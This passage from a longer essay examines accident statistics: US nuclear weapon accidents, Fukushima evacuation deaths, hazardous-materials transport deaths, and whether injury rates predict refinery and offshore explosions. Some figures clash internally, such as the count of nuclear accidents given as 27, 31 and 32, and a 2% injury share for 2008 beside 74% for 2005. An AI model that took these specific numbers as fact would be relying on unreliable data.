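One of the 27 accidents could have been put in a different category. In 1956 a bomber with no weapons aboard skidded off a runway overseas and hit a building where several bombs were stored. *The Oops List*, an article on weapon accidents, describes the classified entry as the loss of a submarine.

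Most of the accidents began with ordinary aircraft mishaps: engines lost power, a tyre burst on take-off, aircraft collided during refuelling, and one attack plane rolled off a ship's lift into the Pacific with its pilot and a bomb. Only one of the 31 accidents described clearly began in the weapon's own material. In 1963 workers in Texas were dismantling an obsolete bomb when, according to the Center for Defense Information, its high explosive began burning spontaneously and set off a much larger amount of high explosive. Three people had minor injuries.

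The deaths that Reese and the Center for Defense Information mention add up to at least 83. This leaves out the crew of a bomber that vanished over the Mediterranean and anyone who died in the classified accident. Nearly all of the 83 died in air crashes or the fires that followed. The deadliest accident killed 19 crew and rescuers in California in 1950, when a bomber crashed and burned and its explosives went off. Conventional explosive in weapons or their components detonated in ten of the 32 accidents. None of the entries attributes a death to radiation.

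Nuclear material spread widely in two accidents, both involving B-52 bombers. In 1966 a bomber and its tanker collided over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosive in two bombs went off when they hit the ground. The Americans took away about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. In 1968 a bomber with four weapons crashed on sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and workers spent four months removing 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. Accidents like these were among the reasons the Air Force ended airborne alert that year. Unredacted's *Document Friday narrative summaries of accidents involving nuclear weapons* (2013) explains that under this programme armed bombers loitered outside Soviet airspace so that they could strike at any time. The list has 31 accidents up to 1968 and one in the twelve years after it. Ending the flights greatly reduced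 the exposure to accidents, but it doesn't explain the whole drop, because missiles had taken over part of the bombers' job and designs had improved.

The absence of a nuclear explosion in 32 accidents is less reassuring than it looks, because many of them couldn't have produced one. With some early designs, crews kept the capsule of nuclear material separate from the bomb. In 14 of the 32 entries the capsule was absent, was a dummy or was kept apart from the weapon. That leaves at most 18 accidents that tested any safeguard other than keeping the capsule out, and a few of those involved only components. If each of the 18 had, for illustration, a 10% chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, there would still be a 15% chance (0.9 to the eighteenth power) of getting through them all without one. For 32 accidents the chance would be about 3%, so an analyst who used the full list would wrongly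 feel able to rule out a risk that high.

### Why Sandia counted over a thousand weapons

Investigative journalists such as Eric Schlosser, who wrote *Command and Control*, a history of weapon accidents, say that the Pentagon's list contains inaccuracies and omits important events, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023). The Center for Defense Information cites a *Newsweek* report that officials told President Kennedy in 1961 of more than 60 accidents since the Second World War, including two accidental launches of nuclear-tipped anti-aircraft missiles. The Pentagon's list has only 20 entries for the period before Kennedy took office.

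A much larger number comes from a 1973 report by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. *The Oops List* cites the report's finding that 1,250 weapons were involved in accidents or incidents between 1950 and 1968. For 272 of them (22%), the circumstances included an impact.

Most of the gap comes from differences in what Sandia and the Pentagon counted. Sandia counted weapons, so a crash with four bombs aboard adds four to its total and one to the Pentagon's. It also included incidents "of varying severity", some as minor as a warhead falling about four feet off a lorry during loading. A column in The Independent gives at least 700 significant incidents for the same years. If that figure comes from the same material, there were fewer than two weapons per incident, and Sandia's lower threshold for severity explains far more of the gap than its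 practice of counting weapons.

The larger count is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how often someone drops a warhead or leaves one in a fire, but presenting it as 1,250 narrow escapes would be misleading. The short list, however, omits incidents that matter, including two mentioned by the Center for Defense Information. A freight train carrying "classified material" from the AEC derailed in New York State in 1958, and a lorry carrying plutonium overturned on an icy Colorado road in 1980. Both were ordinary failures that could have gone worse.

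### Goldsboro, 1961

The accident that most worried weapon engineers happened on 24 January 1961, when the right wing of a B-52 failed over North Carolina. The aircraft was on airborne alert with two hydrogen bombs. It broke up near the town of Goldsboro, and both bombs fell out. Three of the eight crew died, and no one on the ground was killed.

One bomb came down by parachute and landed almost undamaged, but the other fell freely and broke apart on impact. Crews dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland but never found one of its pieces, which contained uranium, so the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

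Investigators from Sandia then worked out what had happened to the bombs as they fell. Their findings appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. The forces of the break-up had mechanically carried out some arming steps that should have required a person to act deliberately. On the bomb with the parachute, one switch stayed in the "safe" position and prevented a nuclear explosion. The bomb that fell freely was not close to detonating, but hitting the ground had moved the same kind of switch to "armed" while damaging it too badly to work.

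An ordinary structural failure started the accident and also disabled several barriers at once. This was a common cause failure. Because such failures can happen, the number of safety devices on a weapon is a poor measure of its safety, since five devices that a single event can defeat offer hardly more protection than one.

Reese correctly cites Goldsboro as a case in which safety devices prevented arming. Robert McNamara, then the defence secretary, later attributed the outcome to "the slightest margin of chance", which was also reasonable because the same type of switch had failed in other incidents. The Air Force could keep flying the bombers if the design had worked, but if luck had prevented arming, the engineers needed a better design and perhaps the bombers should have stayed on the ground until they had one.

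Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge the danger. In 1981 the Center for Defense Information put the yield of each bomb at 24 megatons. Sandia reports that the National Security Archive (2022) later published put it at 4 megatons, which is a sixth as much but still enough to destroy a large city.

The weapon laboratories and the military argued for decades about how much weight to give ordinary failures. A 1959 Sandia study estimated the risk of a spontaneous nuclear explosion at one in a hundred million, but that figure excluded human error. Sandia's engineers developed devices to guard against handling mistakes, which they called "goofproofers". According to a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

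A review in the 1970s found that, for some accident conditions, nobody could predict the chance of a nuclear explosion for any weapon in the stockpile. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement would be enough, since no accidental nuclear explosion had happened. Experts at Sandia found this disturbing, which was reasonable because a run of 18 successes can prove little. They thought four types of weapon needed urgent attention, and the Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979.

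### Damascus, 1980

The last accident on the list happened in September 1980 in the silo of a Titan II, a large nuclear missile, near Damascus, Arkansas. An Air Force repairman doing routine maintenance dropped a heavy wrench socket, which rolled off the work platform, fell towards the bottom of the silo, bounced and hit the missile. Fuel began to leak from a pressurised tank.

The Air Force evacuated the silo complex and the surrounding area and called in specialists from the missile's main support base at Little Rock. About eight and a half hours after the socket hit the missile, fuel vapour in the silo exploded. The explosion killed one of the specialists and injured 21 other Air Force personnel. Searchers recovered the warhead intact, and there was no radioactive contamination.

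The Damascus accident doesn't fit a division between ordinary failures and one main hazard. The initiating event was ordinary, but the harm came from rocket fuel, which is neither nuclear nor found in most workplaces. Someone responsible for missile maintenance would call the fuel the main hazard and code the death as an escalation. Someone responsible for nuclear weapons would code the death as ordinary throughout, and the accident as also a near miss because the missile carried a warhead. An organisation with two major hazards in one place probably needs a separate category for each, or deaths from the less famous one will be counted with those from falls and vehicle crashes.

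The death also came during the response, hours after the initial mistake. Engineers had worried before that responding to an accident could cause further harm. In 1964 a small rocket fired by accident while two airmen were repairing the security system of a missile silo in South Dakota, and the part of the missile holding the warhead fell about 75 feet. Sandia's report on the accident, which the National Security Archive published, found that a careless recovery could itself have caused a serious mishap. Technicians avoided one by keeping the warhead isolated from static and other electricity.

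### Fukushima's evacuation deaths

The response to the Fukushima accident killed far more people than the radiation did. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people eventually left their homes, some on official orders and others on their own initiative. Dozens of patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during the evacuation or soon afterwards, some after long journeys without proper care. Over the following years, many more people died after losing their homes, doctors and daily routines.

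Japan's Reconstruction Agency publishes a count of "disaster-related deaths", which local authorities attribute to the disaster's effects on a person's health and living conditions rather than to direct causes such as drowning or a collapsing building. By the end of 2023, the total for Fukushima Prefecture was a little over 2,300. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed about 1,600 people there.

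Not all of the 2,300 deaths came from the nuclear evacuation, since people who lost their homes to the tsunami also spent months in shelters. The tsunami killed several times as many people in neighbouring Miyagi prefecture as in Fukushima, but Miyagi has fewer than 1,000 disaster-related deaths. Without the nuclear accident, Fukushima's total would probably have been lower than Miyagi's, so the accident and the evacuation may well account for considerably more than 1,000 deaths. The count also depends on whether families apply and on the decisions of local panels, which don't all use the same standard.

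The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation from the accident. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted, for compensation purposes, that radiation had caused one plant worker's death from lung cancer. A record based on the agent of harm would therefore show at most one death from the main hazard. The evacuation deaths, from causes such as pneumonia, strokes and interrupted care, count as side effects in the earlier four-way table. Some residents would have received higher doses if they had stayed, and officials had to decide in the first days without knowing how much more radiation would escape. For frail patients, though, a slower and better equipped evacuation would almost certainly have saved lives.

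## Deaths in the transport of dangerous goods

Between 1991 and 2000, 53,021 people died in crashes involving large trucks in the United States. In *Crashes Involving Trucks Carrying Hazardous Materials*, Craft, an analyst at the federal truck and bus regulator (FMCSA), gives three figures for how many of these deaths involved dangerous goods.

| Deaths counted | Number | Share of the 2,381 |
|---|---|---|
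| In crashes involving a truck that carried hazardous materials | 2,381 | 100% |
| In crashes where such a truck also spilled cargo | 730 | 31% |
| From exposure to the cargo | 117 | 5% |

The driver in the earlier tanker example, who died from the impact while petrol ran into the road, would be in the first two counts but not the third. Most of the real victims also died from something other than the cargo. Craft attributes these deaths mainly to the usual causes of death in truck crashes, such as a heavy vehicle hitting a car or a pedestrian. Even in crashes where cargo spilled, the cargo caused only 16% of the deaths.

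In one place Craft gives the middle figure as 820 (34.4% of the total), but this is almost certainly a slip. The yearly numbers in his table add up to 730 (30.7%), and he uses 730 in his conclusions. The bottom row of the table also gives 34.4%, so the error would be easy to copy.

The figure of 117 is less reliable than the other two, which come from a University of Michigan file that records what each truck in a fatal crash was carrying and whether the cargo spilled. The 117 comes from carriers' reports to the government, which at the time accepted them only from interstate carriers. Carriers working within one state operated about a quarter of the hazardous-materials trucks in fatal crashes. If their cargo was as deadly as that of interstate carriers, the true figure would be nearer 156, plus any deaths that interstate carriers failed to report.

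Craft's count may also err in the other direction, by including deaths unrelated to vehicle accidents. *Hazardous Materials Fatalities, Injuries, Accidents, and Property Damage Data*, the national table, also shows 117 highway deaths for the same ten years, but officials coded only 97 of them as related to a vehicle accident. Craft probably used the total for all highway incidents, which would include about 20 people who died in other ways, perhaps while unloading a tank. Neither correction changes the cargo's share of deaths much. It is 4% with 97 deaths and just under 7% with 156.

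Which figure to use depends on the decision. An engineer considering a stronger tank should start from the deaths that the cargo caused, because a stronger tank won't help somebody whose car has gone under a trailer. A planner choosing between trucks and a pipeline should start from all 2,381 deaths, since most of those crashes wouldn't have happened without the trucks. The middle figure gives a rough ceiling on deaths from spilled cargo, but it is the one readers are most likely to misread, because "died in a crash with a chemical spill" sounds like "died from a chemical spill".

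The cargo can also contribute to a crash without escaping. More than a third of the hazardous-materials trucks in fatal crashes rolled over, compared with 12% of other trucks. Two-thirds of them had tank bodies, and a tank of liquid is top-heavy and its contents slosh in a bend. But milk tankers have the same problem, so these rollovers still count as ordinary failures under the milk test.

Spills are harder to explain that way. Among tank trucks in fatal crashes, 36% of hazardous loads spilled, compared with 26% of other loads. Police may be more likely to record a petrol leak than a milk leak, but Craft found the difference in spill rates very concerning.

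### Crashes, leaks and damage

Truck-crash files leave out most dangerous goods incidents. As in the 2006 figures given earlier, most incidents in 2005 came from human error or failed packages, while a few crashes caused most of the damage. FHWA counted 14,624 incidents across all forms of transport that year. Only 315 of them (about 2%) were vehicle crashes or derailments, but these caused nearly 80% of the property damage. FHWA put their share of the damage at nearly three quarters for 2003, and its *Freight Facts and Figures 2011* (2011) gives 85% for 2010.

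The national table, which has slightly revised figures, also makes it possible to compare deaths and injuries. These are the shares that officials attributed to crashes and derailments in two years:

| | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 2% | 2% |
| Property damage | 79% | 78% |
| Deaths from the material | 85% | 78% |
| Injuries from the material | 74% | 2% |

In 2005 the average crash or derailment did about $116,000 of damage, roughly 150 times as much as the average incident of any other kind. Some of that was presumably the cost of wrecked vehicles, which has little to do with their cargo.

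The difference in injuries between the two years comes mostly from one accident. In January 2005 a train accident in Graniteville, South Carolina, released chlorine that killed nine people and injured 631. Another derailment, in Montana in 1996, also released chlorine and caused 787 minor injuries. Without those two accidents, crashes and derailments account for only about 12% of the injuries between 1990 and 2008. Somebody trying to prevent injuries in a typical year should therefore probably look first at loading docks and packaging, and somebody trying to prevent deaths at crashes. Because all of these are ordinary failures, advice to "pay more attention to ordinary failures" is too vague for a regulator to act on.

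### The 1996 air crash

The national table lists 120 deaths from hazardous materials in 1996, ten times the figure for a typical year. Of these, 110 were on ValuJet Flight 592, which caught fire soon after leaving Miami on 11 May and crashed into the Everglades, killing everybody on board.

The fire started in the hold among chemical oxygen generators, which supply oxygen to passengers' masks through a reaction that gives off a lot of heat. A maintenance contractor had removed them from other aircraft and sent them for shipment without the safety caps that prevent accidental firing. The paperwork described them as empty, and nobody declared them as dangerous goods. Accident investigators also blamed the airline for poor oversight of its contractor, and the federal aviation regulator for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

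This case is an escalation in the four-way table. The missing caps and the wrong description were ordinary failures, but a box of ordinary aircraft parts with the same paperwork would have arrived safely in Atlanta. A coder who recorded only how the victims were hurt would record an air crash and might miss the cargo. Officials attributed the deaths to the cargo but didn't code them as accident-related, because that label covers vehicle accidents and derailments, and here the fire came before the crash.

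By addition, the table has 349 deaths from 1990 to 2008, so this one flight accounts for 31.5% of them. It also changes several conclusions that an analyst might draw:

- The average is 18 deaths a year with the flight and between 12 and 13 without it. The median barely moves, from 12 to 11.
- Crashes and derailments account for 56% of deaths with the flight and 82% without it.
- Air transport has about half as many deaths as the highways with the flight (110 against 219), and none at all without it.

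Dropping the flight as an outlier would be wrong, since 110 people died and the same mistakes could have happened again. Still, 110 deaths in 19 years is not a good estimate of the yearly risk in the air. An analyst who started the count in 1997 would find no air deaths, and one who looked only at 1996 would think that aircraft were by far the most dangerous way to move chemicals.

Later revisions can change the totals too. FHWA first reported five deaths for 2003, all on the highways, but by October 2009 the national table listed 15. For 1991 to 2000, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Hazardous Materials Transportation Fatalities, Injuries, and Incidents* (2012) lists 111 highway deaths, while the other table lists 117. Because the yearly numbers are so small, a few late or reclassified reports can look like a trend.

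### Rates per mile and per ton

Fatal crashes have to be compared with the amount of freight carried, because far more trucks carry ordinary goods such as furniture than hazardous materials such as petrol. Between 1991 and 2000, hazardous-materials trucks made up 4.2% of the large trucks in fatal crashes. They carried about 7% of truck freight measured in *ton-miles* (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), so they had roughly 40% fewer fatal crashes than their share of the freight would suggest. Craft says carriers and regulators can take satisfaction in this.

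The comparison may make hazardous-material trucks look somewhat safer than they are. The number of collisions depends mainly on how far vehicles travel, and a full petrol tanker covers many ton-miles in each mile. Other trucks often run half full or empty, which adds miles and crashes but few ton-miles. However, a 1996 survey supports Craft's conclusion. It found that 7.2% of trucks were carrying enough hazardous material to need a warning placard, which is also well above 4.2%.

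The choice between miles and ton-miles can also change whether a new policy appears to improve safety. Suppose a firm moves 1,000 tons of petrol 100 miles in fifty 20-ton loads, then switches to twenty-five 40-ton loads. The ton-miles stay at 100,000, but the loaded vehicle-miles fall from 5,000 to 2,500. If the larger trucks crash as often per mile as the smaller ones, collisions per vehicle-mile stay the same, while collisions per ton-mile halve. The firm has probably prevented some deaths from ordinary collisions, but each tank that breaks can now release twice as much petrol, which neither rate shows by itself.

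Rates can also reverse a ranking of materials. PHMSA's *2019–2020 Biennial Report* (2023) gives each material a hazard rating, covering all forms of transport over the ten fiscal years from 2011 to 2020. The formula is:

rating = (deaths + 0.266 × major injuries) ÷ millions of ton-miles × 10,000

The 0.266 comes from government guidance on valuing severe injuries relative to deaths. The ton-miles are the average of estimates for 2012 and 2017.

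| Material | Deaths | Major injuries | Ton-miles (millions) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfumery products | 2 | 0 | 143 | 139.9 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 8 | 43 | 5,773 | 33.7 |
| Chlorine | 0 | 5 | 1,396 | 9.5 |
| Petrol | 58 | 26 | 72,359 | 9.0 |

Petrol killed more people than the 14 other materials on PHMSA's list combined, but it has the lowest rating of the 15 because Americans transport so much of it. Perfume has the highest rating, but this is based on two deaths, which are too few to support any conclusion about perfume.

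Chlorine's rating, by contrast, looks modest because the Graniteville accident happened before the ten-year period began. If a similar accident had fallen within it, the nine deaths alone would have raised the rating from 9.5 to about 74, second only to perfume. PHMSA acknowledges that ten years is still short for rare, severe events and warns against basing policy on the rankings. That warning seems right for chlorine and perfume, but the petrol figures are based on many more deaths and are probably more reliable.

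The comparison between road and rail has the same difficulty. CBS News concluded from ten years of federal data that accidents with hazardous chemicals are far more likely on the roads than on the railways. Trucks carry many more shipments, which could explain the difference, but the available rates are also higher for trucks. According to Transportation Today, the railways' trade association puts incidents per 100 million gross ton-miles at under 0.5 for rail and under seven for trucks. The association is an interested party and its figures appear to cover all freight, so they are only a rough guide to hazardous cargo. But rail releases cost more per incident than highway or pipeline spills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freight Rail Safety Issues in the 119th Congress* (2026).

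### Whether the pattern still holds

The most recent US figures show many dangerous goods incidents but few deaths. PHMSA receives 15,000 to 22,000 incident reports a year. In each fiscal year from 2011 to 2020, between 17 and 38 of the reported incidents involved a death or major injury. *Transportation Chemical Incidents* (2025), from Chemical Facility Security News, counted 544 incidents in the federal database for one week of October 2025, 510 of them on highways. Two were serious and nobody died. The number of reports has risen, but PHMSA thinks this could reflect online shopping and more diligent reporting. Incidents with a death or major injury have shown no clear trend, even though hazardous ton-miles grew by 24% between 2012 and 2017.

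Fewer trucks carrying dangerous goods are also involved in fatal crashes than in the 1990s, when the average was 203 a year. There were 120 in 2019, or 2.4% of all large trucks in fatal crashes, according to FMCSA's *Large Trucks in Crashes by Hazardous Materials (HM) Cargo and Crash Severity* (2023). Part of the fall may come from the change of source, because the Michigan compilers identified cargo more carefully than the federal compilers do. Total deaths in large-truck crashes have hardly changed, at 5,340 in 2024 according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), compared with about 5,300 a year in the 1990s.

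If crashes involving these 120 trucks killed as many people per truck as in Craft's decade, about 140 people died in them. The 15 materials on PHMSA's list caused about eight deaths a year across all forms of transport. That suggests roughly 18 deaths in these crashes for every death from the cargo, compared with 20 in the 1990s. The estimate is crude because the list omits some materials, but deaths in these crashes still seem to far outnumber deaths from the cargo.

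In 2024, 963 people died on American railways, mostly trespassers and people at level crossings. According to the Congressional Research Service, no hazardous-materials spill from a train has killed anyone in the United States for over a decade. The spill from the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, which probably began with an overheated wheel bearing, killed no one. But the record is clean partly because it excludes Canada. In 2013 an unattended oil train with too few handbrakes set rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fire killed 47 people.

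European figures are harder to compare. INE, Spain's statistics office, counted six accidents involving the carriage of hazardous goods in 2024, and 42 in the 13 years from 2012. Spain's smaller size can't explain the gap between these figures and the more than 15,000 American incidents, so the two countries must be counting very different things. INE's series also covers accidents rather than deaths, so it can't be used to confirm or refute the American pattern.

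Thirteen years with few deaths would not show that the risk in Spain is low. In 1978 an overfilled tanker of liquefied propylene burst beside a campsite there, and the fire killed more than 200 people, about as many as hazardous materials killed on all American highways between 1990 and 2008.

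## Whether injury rates reveal the risk of explosion or release

A refinery may run for thirty years without a large explosion, but a worker there will probably twist an ankle or cut a hand in any given month. Managers in oil, gas and chemicals usually can't measure the risk of explosion directly, so they have often used the injury rate as a guide to it. Engineers call the prevention of everyday injuries *personal safety* and the prevention of large releases, fires and explosions *process safety*. The injury rate could indicate the risk of both kinds of accident only if they rise and fall together.

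### What kills oil and gas workers

Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) traced 470 deaths of American oil and gas extraction workers between 2014 and 2019. Wingate, Ramirez-Cardenas and colleagues, in *Fatalities in Oil and Gas Extraction Database*, give these causes:

| Cause | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle incidents | 126 | 27% |
| Contact injuries, such as being crushed or struck | 102 | 22% |
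| Explosions, including bursts of pressure | 68 | 14% |
| Heart attacks with no known work exposure | 56 | 12% |
| Falls | 23 | 5% |
| Harmful substances | 16 | 3% |
| Electrocution | 16 | 3% |
| Other or unknown | 63 | 13% |

Vehicles and falls killed 149 people, while explosions and harmful substances killed 84. Including contact injuries and electrocutions, ordinary causes killed about three times as many people as the main hazard. The ratio in the Atomic Energy Commission's record was more than 50 to 1, so the main hazard caused a much larger share of deaths in oil and gas than in the Commission's record.

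The count omits some road deaths and may also understate deaths from the main hazard. Employers don't have to tell OSHA about deaths in crashes on public roads, and the researchers found 56 more of these in Texas crash files for 2017 to 2019. They also found a possible work exposure in 13 further deaths, all from heart attacks and included in the last row of the table. Hydrocarbon vapour from an opened tank can cause a heart attack or a death that looks like one, so a coroner may record a death from the main hazard as natural.

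Even among the 32 incidents that killed more than one worker, vehicles were involved in 16, which killed 41 people, while 11 were explosions, which killed 29. Mason, Retzer and colleagues (2015), in *Occupational fatalities during the oil and gas boom*, counted 1,189 deaths in the same industry from 2003 to 2013, 40% of them in transport. Fires and explosions again accounted for about 14%, although those years include the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

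The proportions vary much more among members of the International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP), who voluntarily submit figures for exploration and production worldwide. In 2024 explosions, fires and burns killed 13 of the 32 workers who died (41%), in only five incidents, while land transport killed four, according to JPT's *Report Presents Complex Safety Picture as Fatalities Rise but Fatality Rate Dips* (2025). A draft of the following year's report, IOGP (2026), attributes only 6 of 52 deaths (12%) to explosions, fires and burns. The draft's total matches the published one, though the breakdown may have changed before publication. In the draft's figures for the five years from 2021, this category accounts for 28 of 164 deaths (17%), ranging from none to 13 a year. Depending on the year chosen, explosions can therefore appear to be the leading cause of death or to hardly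 matter.

These sources leave out refineries and chemical plants, and they count only workers. In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people, most of whom lived nearby. A table of workers' deaths would omit nearly all of them.

### The triangles of Heinrich and Bird

The idea that small accidents reveal the risk of large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 minor injuries and one a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

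Heinrich's "major" injuries included any reported to an insurer or to state compensation officials, so the top category of his triangle includes injuries much less serious than a death, let alone the harm from an explosion. Nobody seems to have his original files, and Fred Manuele, a safety consultant who compared the editions of the book, couldn't establish how Heinrich had arrived at the figure of 300 no-injury accidents. Insurers have little reason to record such accidents.

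Frank Bird, of the Insurance Company of North America, produced a better documented version of the accident triangle in 1969. He analysed about 1.75 million accidents that 297 companies reported. For each serious injury, he found about 10 minor injuries and 30 accidents that only damaged property. His figure of 600 near misses per serious injury came from about 4,000 hours of interviews with workers, so it depends on what they remembered and were willing to admit.

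Even if the ratios are correct, a company that halves its small accidents will also halve its large ones only if the ratio stays the same when it intervenes. It often won't, because the bottom of the triangle contains many accidents that could hardly have killed anybody. In 2024, IOGP's members had 946 injuries that kept somebody off work for at least a day, and 206 of them were slips and trips on level ground. Halving these would have cut the total by 11%. On the draft figures, it would have saved none of the 32 people who died, because none of them died from a slip or trip.

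This objection applies only partly to Heinrich, who limited his claim to accidents "of the same kind." A hundred small gas leaks may well help in estimating the chance of a large one. People who adopted his triangle tended to drop the phrase and add up incidents of every kind, and the total they used was usually the injury rate.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. Shortly before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed about 8 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never went off. The liquid overflowed the tower, pushed open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited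 the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum beneath the stack.

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, found in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that the refinery's very low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of process safety. The report also explains that BP counted a death the same as any other recordable injury when calculating the rate. A death would therefore barely have changed the figure that managers watched, though 23 people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years.

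BP had worked hard on personal safety. In 2001 the refinery's managers blamed unsafe acts for 90% of injuries, close to the 88% of accidents that Heinrich had attributed to them 70 years earlier. Staff reported 48,000 observations of people at work in 2004 under an expanded programme to correct such acts. The programme didn't normally cover equipment or management. Total maintenance spending had fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999. An internal study in 2002 called personal safety at the refinery excellent but warned of a possible major accident, because there had been more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years.

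Other warnings resembled the accident even more closely. Eight serious releases had come from the same vent stack in earlier years, and liquid had risen too high in the tower during most previous start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, investigated these events. The releases and overfilled towers were warnings of the larger accident, but they hurt too few people to show up in the injury rate.

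On the CSB's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel, officially the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), examined all five of BP's American refineries and concluded that the company had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence of acceptable process safety. BP seemed to have a fairly effective system for personal safety, but it wrongly thought the same system dealt with explosions. BP tracked some relevant measures but apparently didn't understand or accept what they implied, and the reports that reached senior levels combined the separate refineries' figures into a total.

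The panel noted that BP was "not alone" in using injury rates this way. The CSB found that OSHA similarly concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates and so gave less attention to rare catastrophes.

These findings are strong evidence that a refinery can have a low injury rate and a high risk of explosion. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because investigators study refineries that have already exploded. If every refinery in the country had a low injury rate, the next one to explode would have one too, and that alone would be little evidence of how injury rates relate to explosion risk.

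### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Five years later BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by Transocean. On 20 April 2010 the crew misread a pressure test of the well's cement seal. Oil and gas then rose to the rig and exploded, killing 11 people, and the well leaked for 87 days. Executives from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

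The crew's record was respectable but not extraordinary. About 126 people were aboard. If that many worked 12-hour shifts all year, they would have worked about 4 million hours over the seven years. At the offshore rate in IOGP's draft for 2024, 0.39 lost-time injuries per million hours, an average rig would have roughly a one in five chance of going that long without one. Rates were higher in the 2000s, so the crew's record was somewhat better than this estimate suggests. However, the record gave no information about the cement.

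In July 2012 the CSB reported that BP and Transocean had concentrated on matters such as worker injury rates rather than on the drilling process. One of its investigators saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City (Insurance Journal, 2012). The CSB thought that trade associations and US regulators also relied too heavily on injury and fatality data, according to SHP's *Process-safety oversights highlighted in Deepwater and Texas City* (2012).

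In 2011 Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, despite the deaths in the Gulf, and it paid executives safety bonuses on that basis. The claim was presumably correct by the company's own formula, which relied heavily on the rate of recordable incidents. After public criticism, executives gave bonus money to a fund for the victims' families.

### Whether small accidents predict large ones at the same site

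The triangle can support a predictive claim, that sites with many small accidents are more likely to have a large one, and a causal claim, that whatever causes the small accidents also causes the large ones.

Injury rates can predict explosions even when preventing the injuries would not prevent the explosions. If a manager never repairs anything, his site may have loose handrails, which lead to falls, and a stuck relief valve, which may one day lead to an explosion. Frequent falls at his site indicate a higher risk of explosion, but tightening the handrails won't free the valve. Small and large leaks can also share a cause, such as worn gaskets, without the injury rate predicting either. This happens at a plant where most injuries are sprained ankles that have nothing to do with leaks.

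Industry-wide figures are only a crude test of whether injury rates predict deaths, and the most recent ones don't support the triangle. *Monthly Reflections June 2026* (Frost, 2026) reports that the recordable injury rate among IOGP's members fell by 6% in 2025 while the fatal accident rate rose by 75%. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, because fatal incidents rose from 21 to 40 even though people worked fewer hours. Over ten years, the draft figures range from 53 to 122 recordable injuries per death, although many trainers teach the ratio as fixed.

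Two smaller groups of contractors had results in the same direction. Drilling contractors worldwide cut their recordable rate by nearly 11% in 2025, but deaths rose from eight to nine, according to Drilling Contractor's *2025 IADC ISP annual report* (2026). Marine contractors had seven deaths, up from three the year before, according to OGN. A change of one death is just noise, and an increase of four isn't much stronger evidence.

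Studies that follow individual sites are more useful, and they give Heinrich more support. In the largest, published in 2018, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore of NIOSH used government records on more than 25,000 American mining sites over 13 years to test whether a site's less severe injuries predicted a later death there. The injuries did predict deaths, though the strength of the link depended on how the researchers defined the lower levels of the triangle. The same year, Marshall, Hirmas and Singer developed a statistical test of the triangle, applied it to accident data from Chile, and also found that minor and serious accidents were related.

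Some older studies point the other way. In Finnish construction, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that deaths and non-fatal accidents tended to move in opposite directions over the years. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of killing passengers. Differences in reporting might explain both results. An airline that reports every burst tyre will look more accident-prone than one that doesn't, but it may well be safer. Pressure to report less makes an operation look safer than it is. At Texas City some workers feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and a bonus for a low injury rate gives everyone a reason to report injuries as less serious than they are.

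A site with many injuries is probably somewhat more likely to have a death. But most deaths in American mining come from machinery, vehicles and falling rock, so the mining result mainly shows that ordinary accidents predict other ordinary accidents. It doesn't show that injuries predict explosions.

It would be very hard to test directly whether injury rates reveal the risk of a major explosion. Suppose we watch 100 refineries for ten years, each with an average 1% chance of a major explosion in any year, and we see ten explosions. Suppose the 50 refineries with the higher injury rates are twice as likely to explode as the other 50. To reach the usual standard of statistical significance, at least nine of the ten explosions would have to fall in the high-injury half, which would happen only about 10% of the time. A study like this would usually miss even this large effect, so failing to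 find a link is weak evidence that there isn't one. By the same reasoning, managers who trusted the injury rate had no good evidence for doing so.

### Whether they share causes

Linda Bellamy, a safety researcher, examined the question of causes in a 2015 paper in *Safety Science*. She used data on about 23,000 serious workplace accidents in the Netherlands between 1998 and 2009. Analysts had sorted the accidents into 36 types of hazard, such as falls from ladders, contact with moving machine parts and releases from closed containers. For each type, they drew a diagram of the barriers that had failed and the harm that followed. Bellamy could then build a separate triangle for each hazard.

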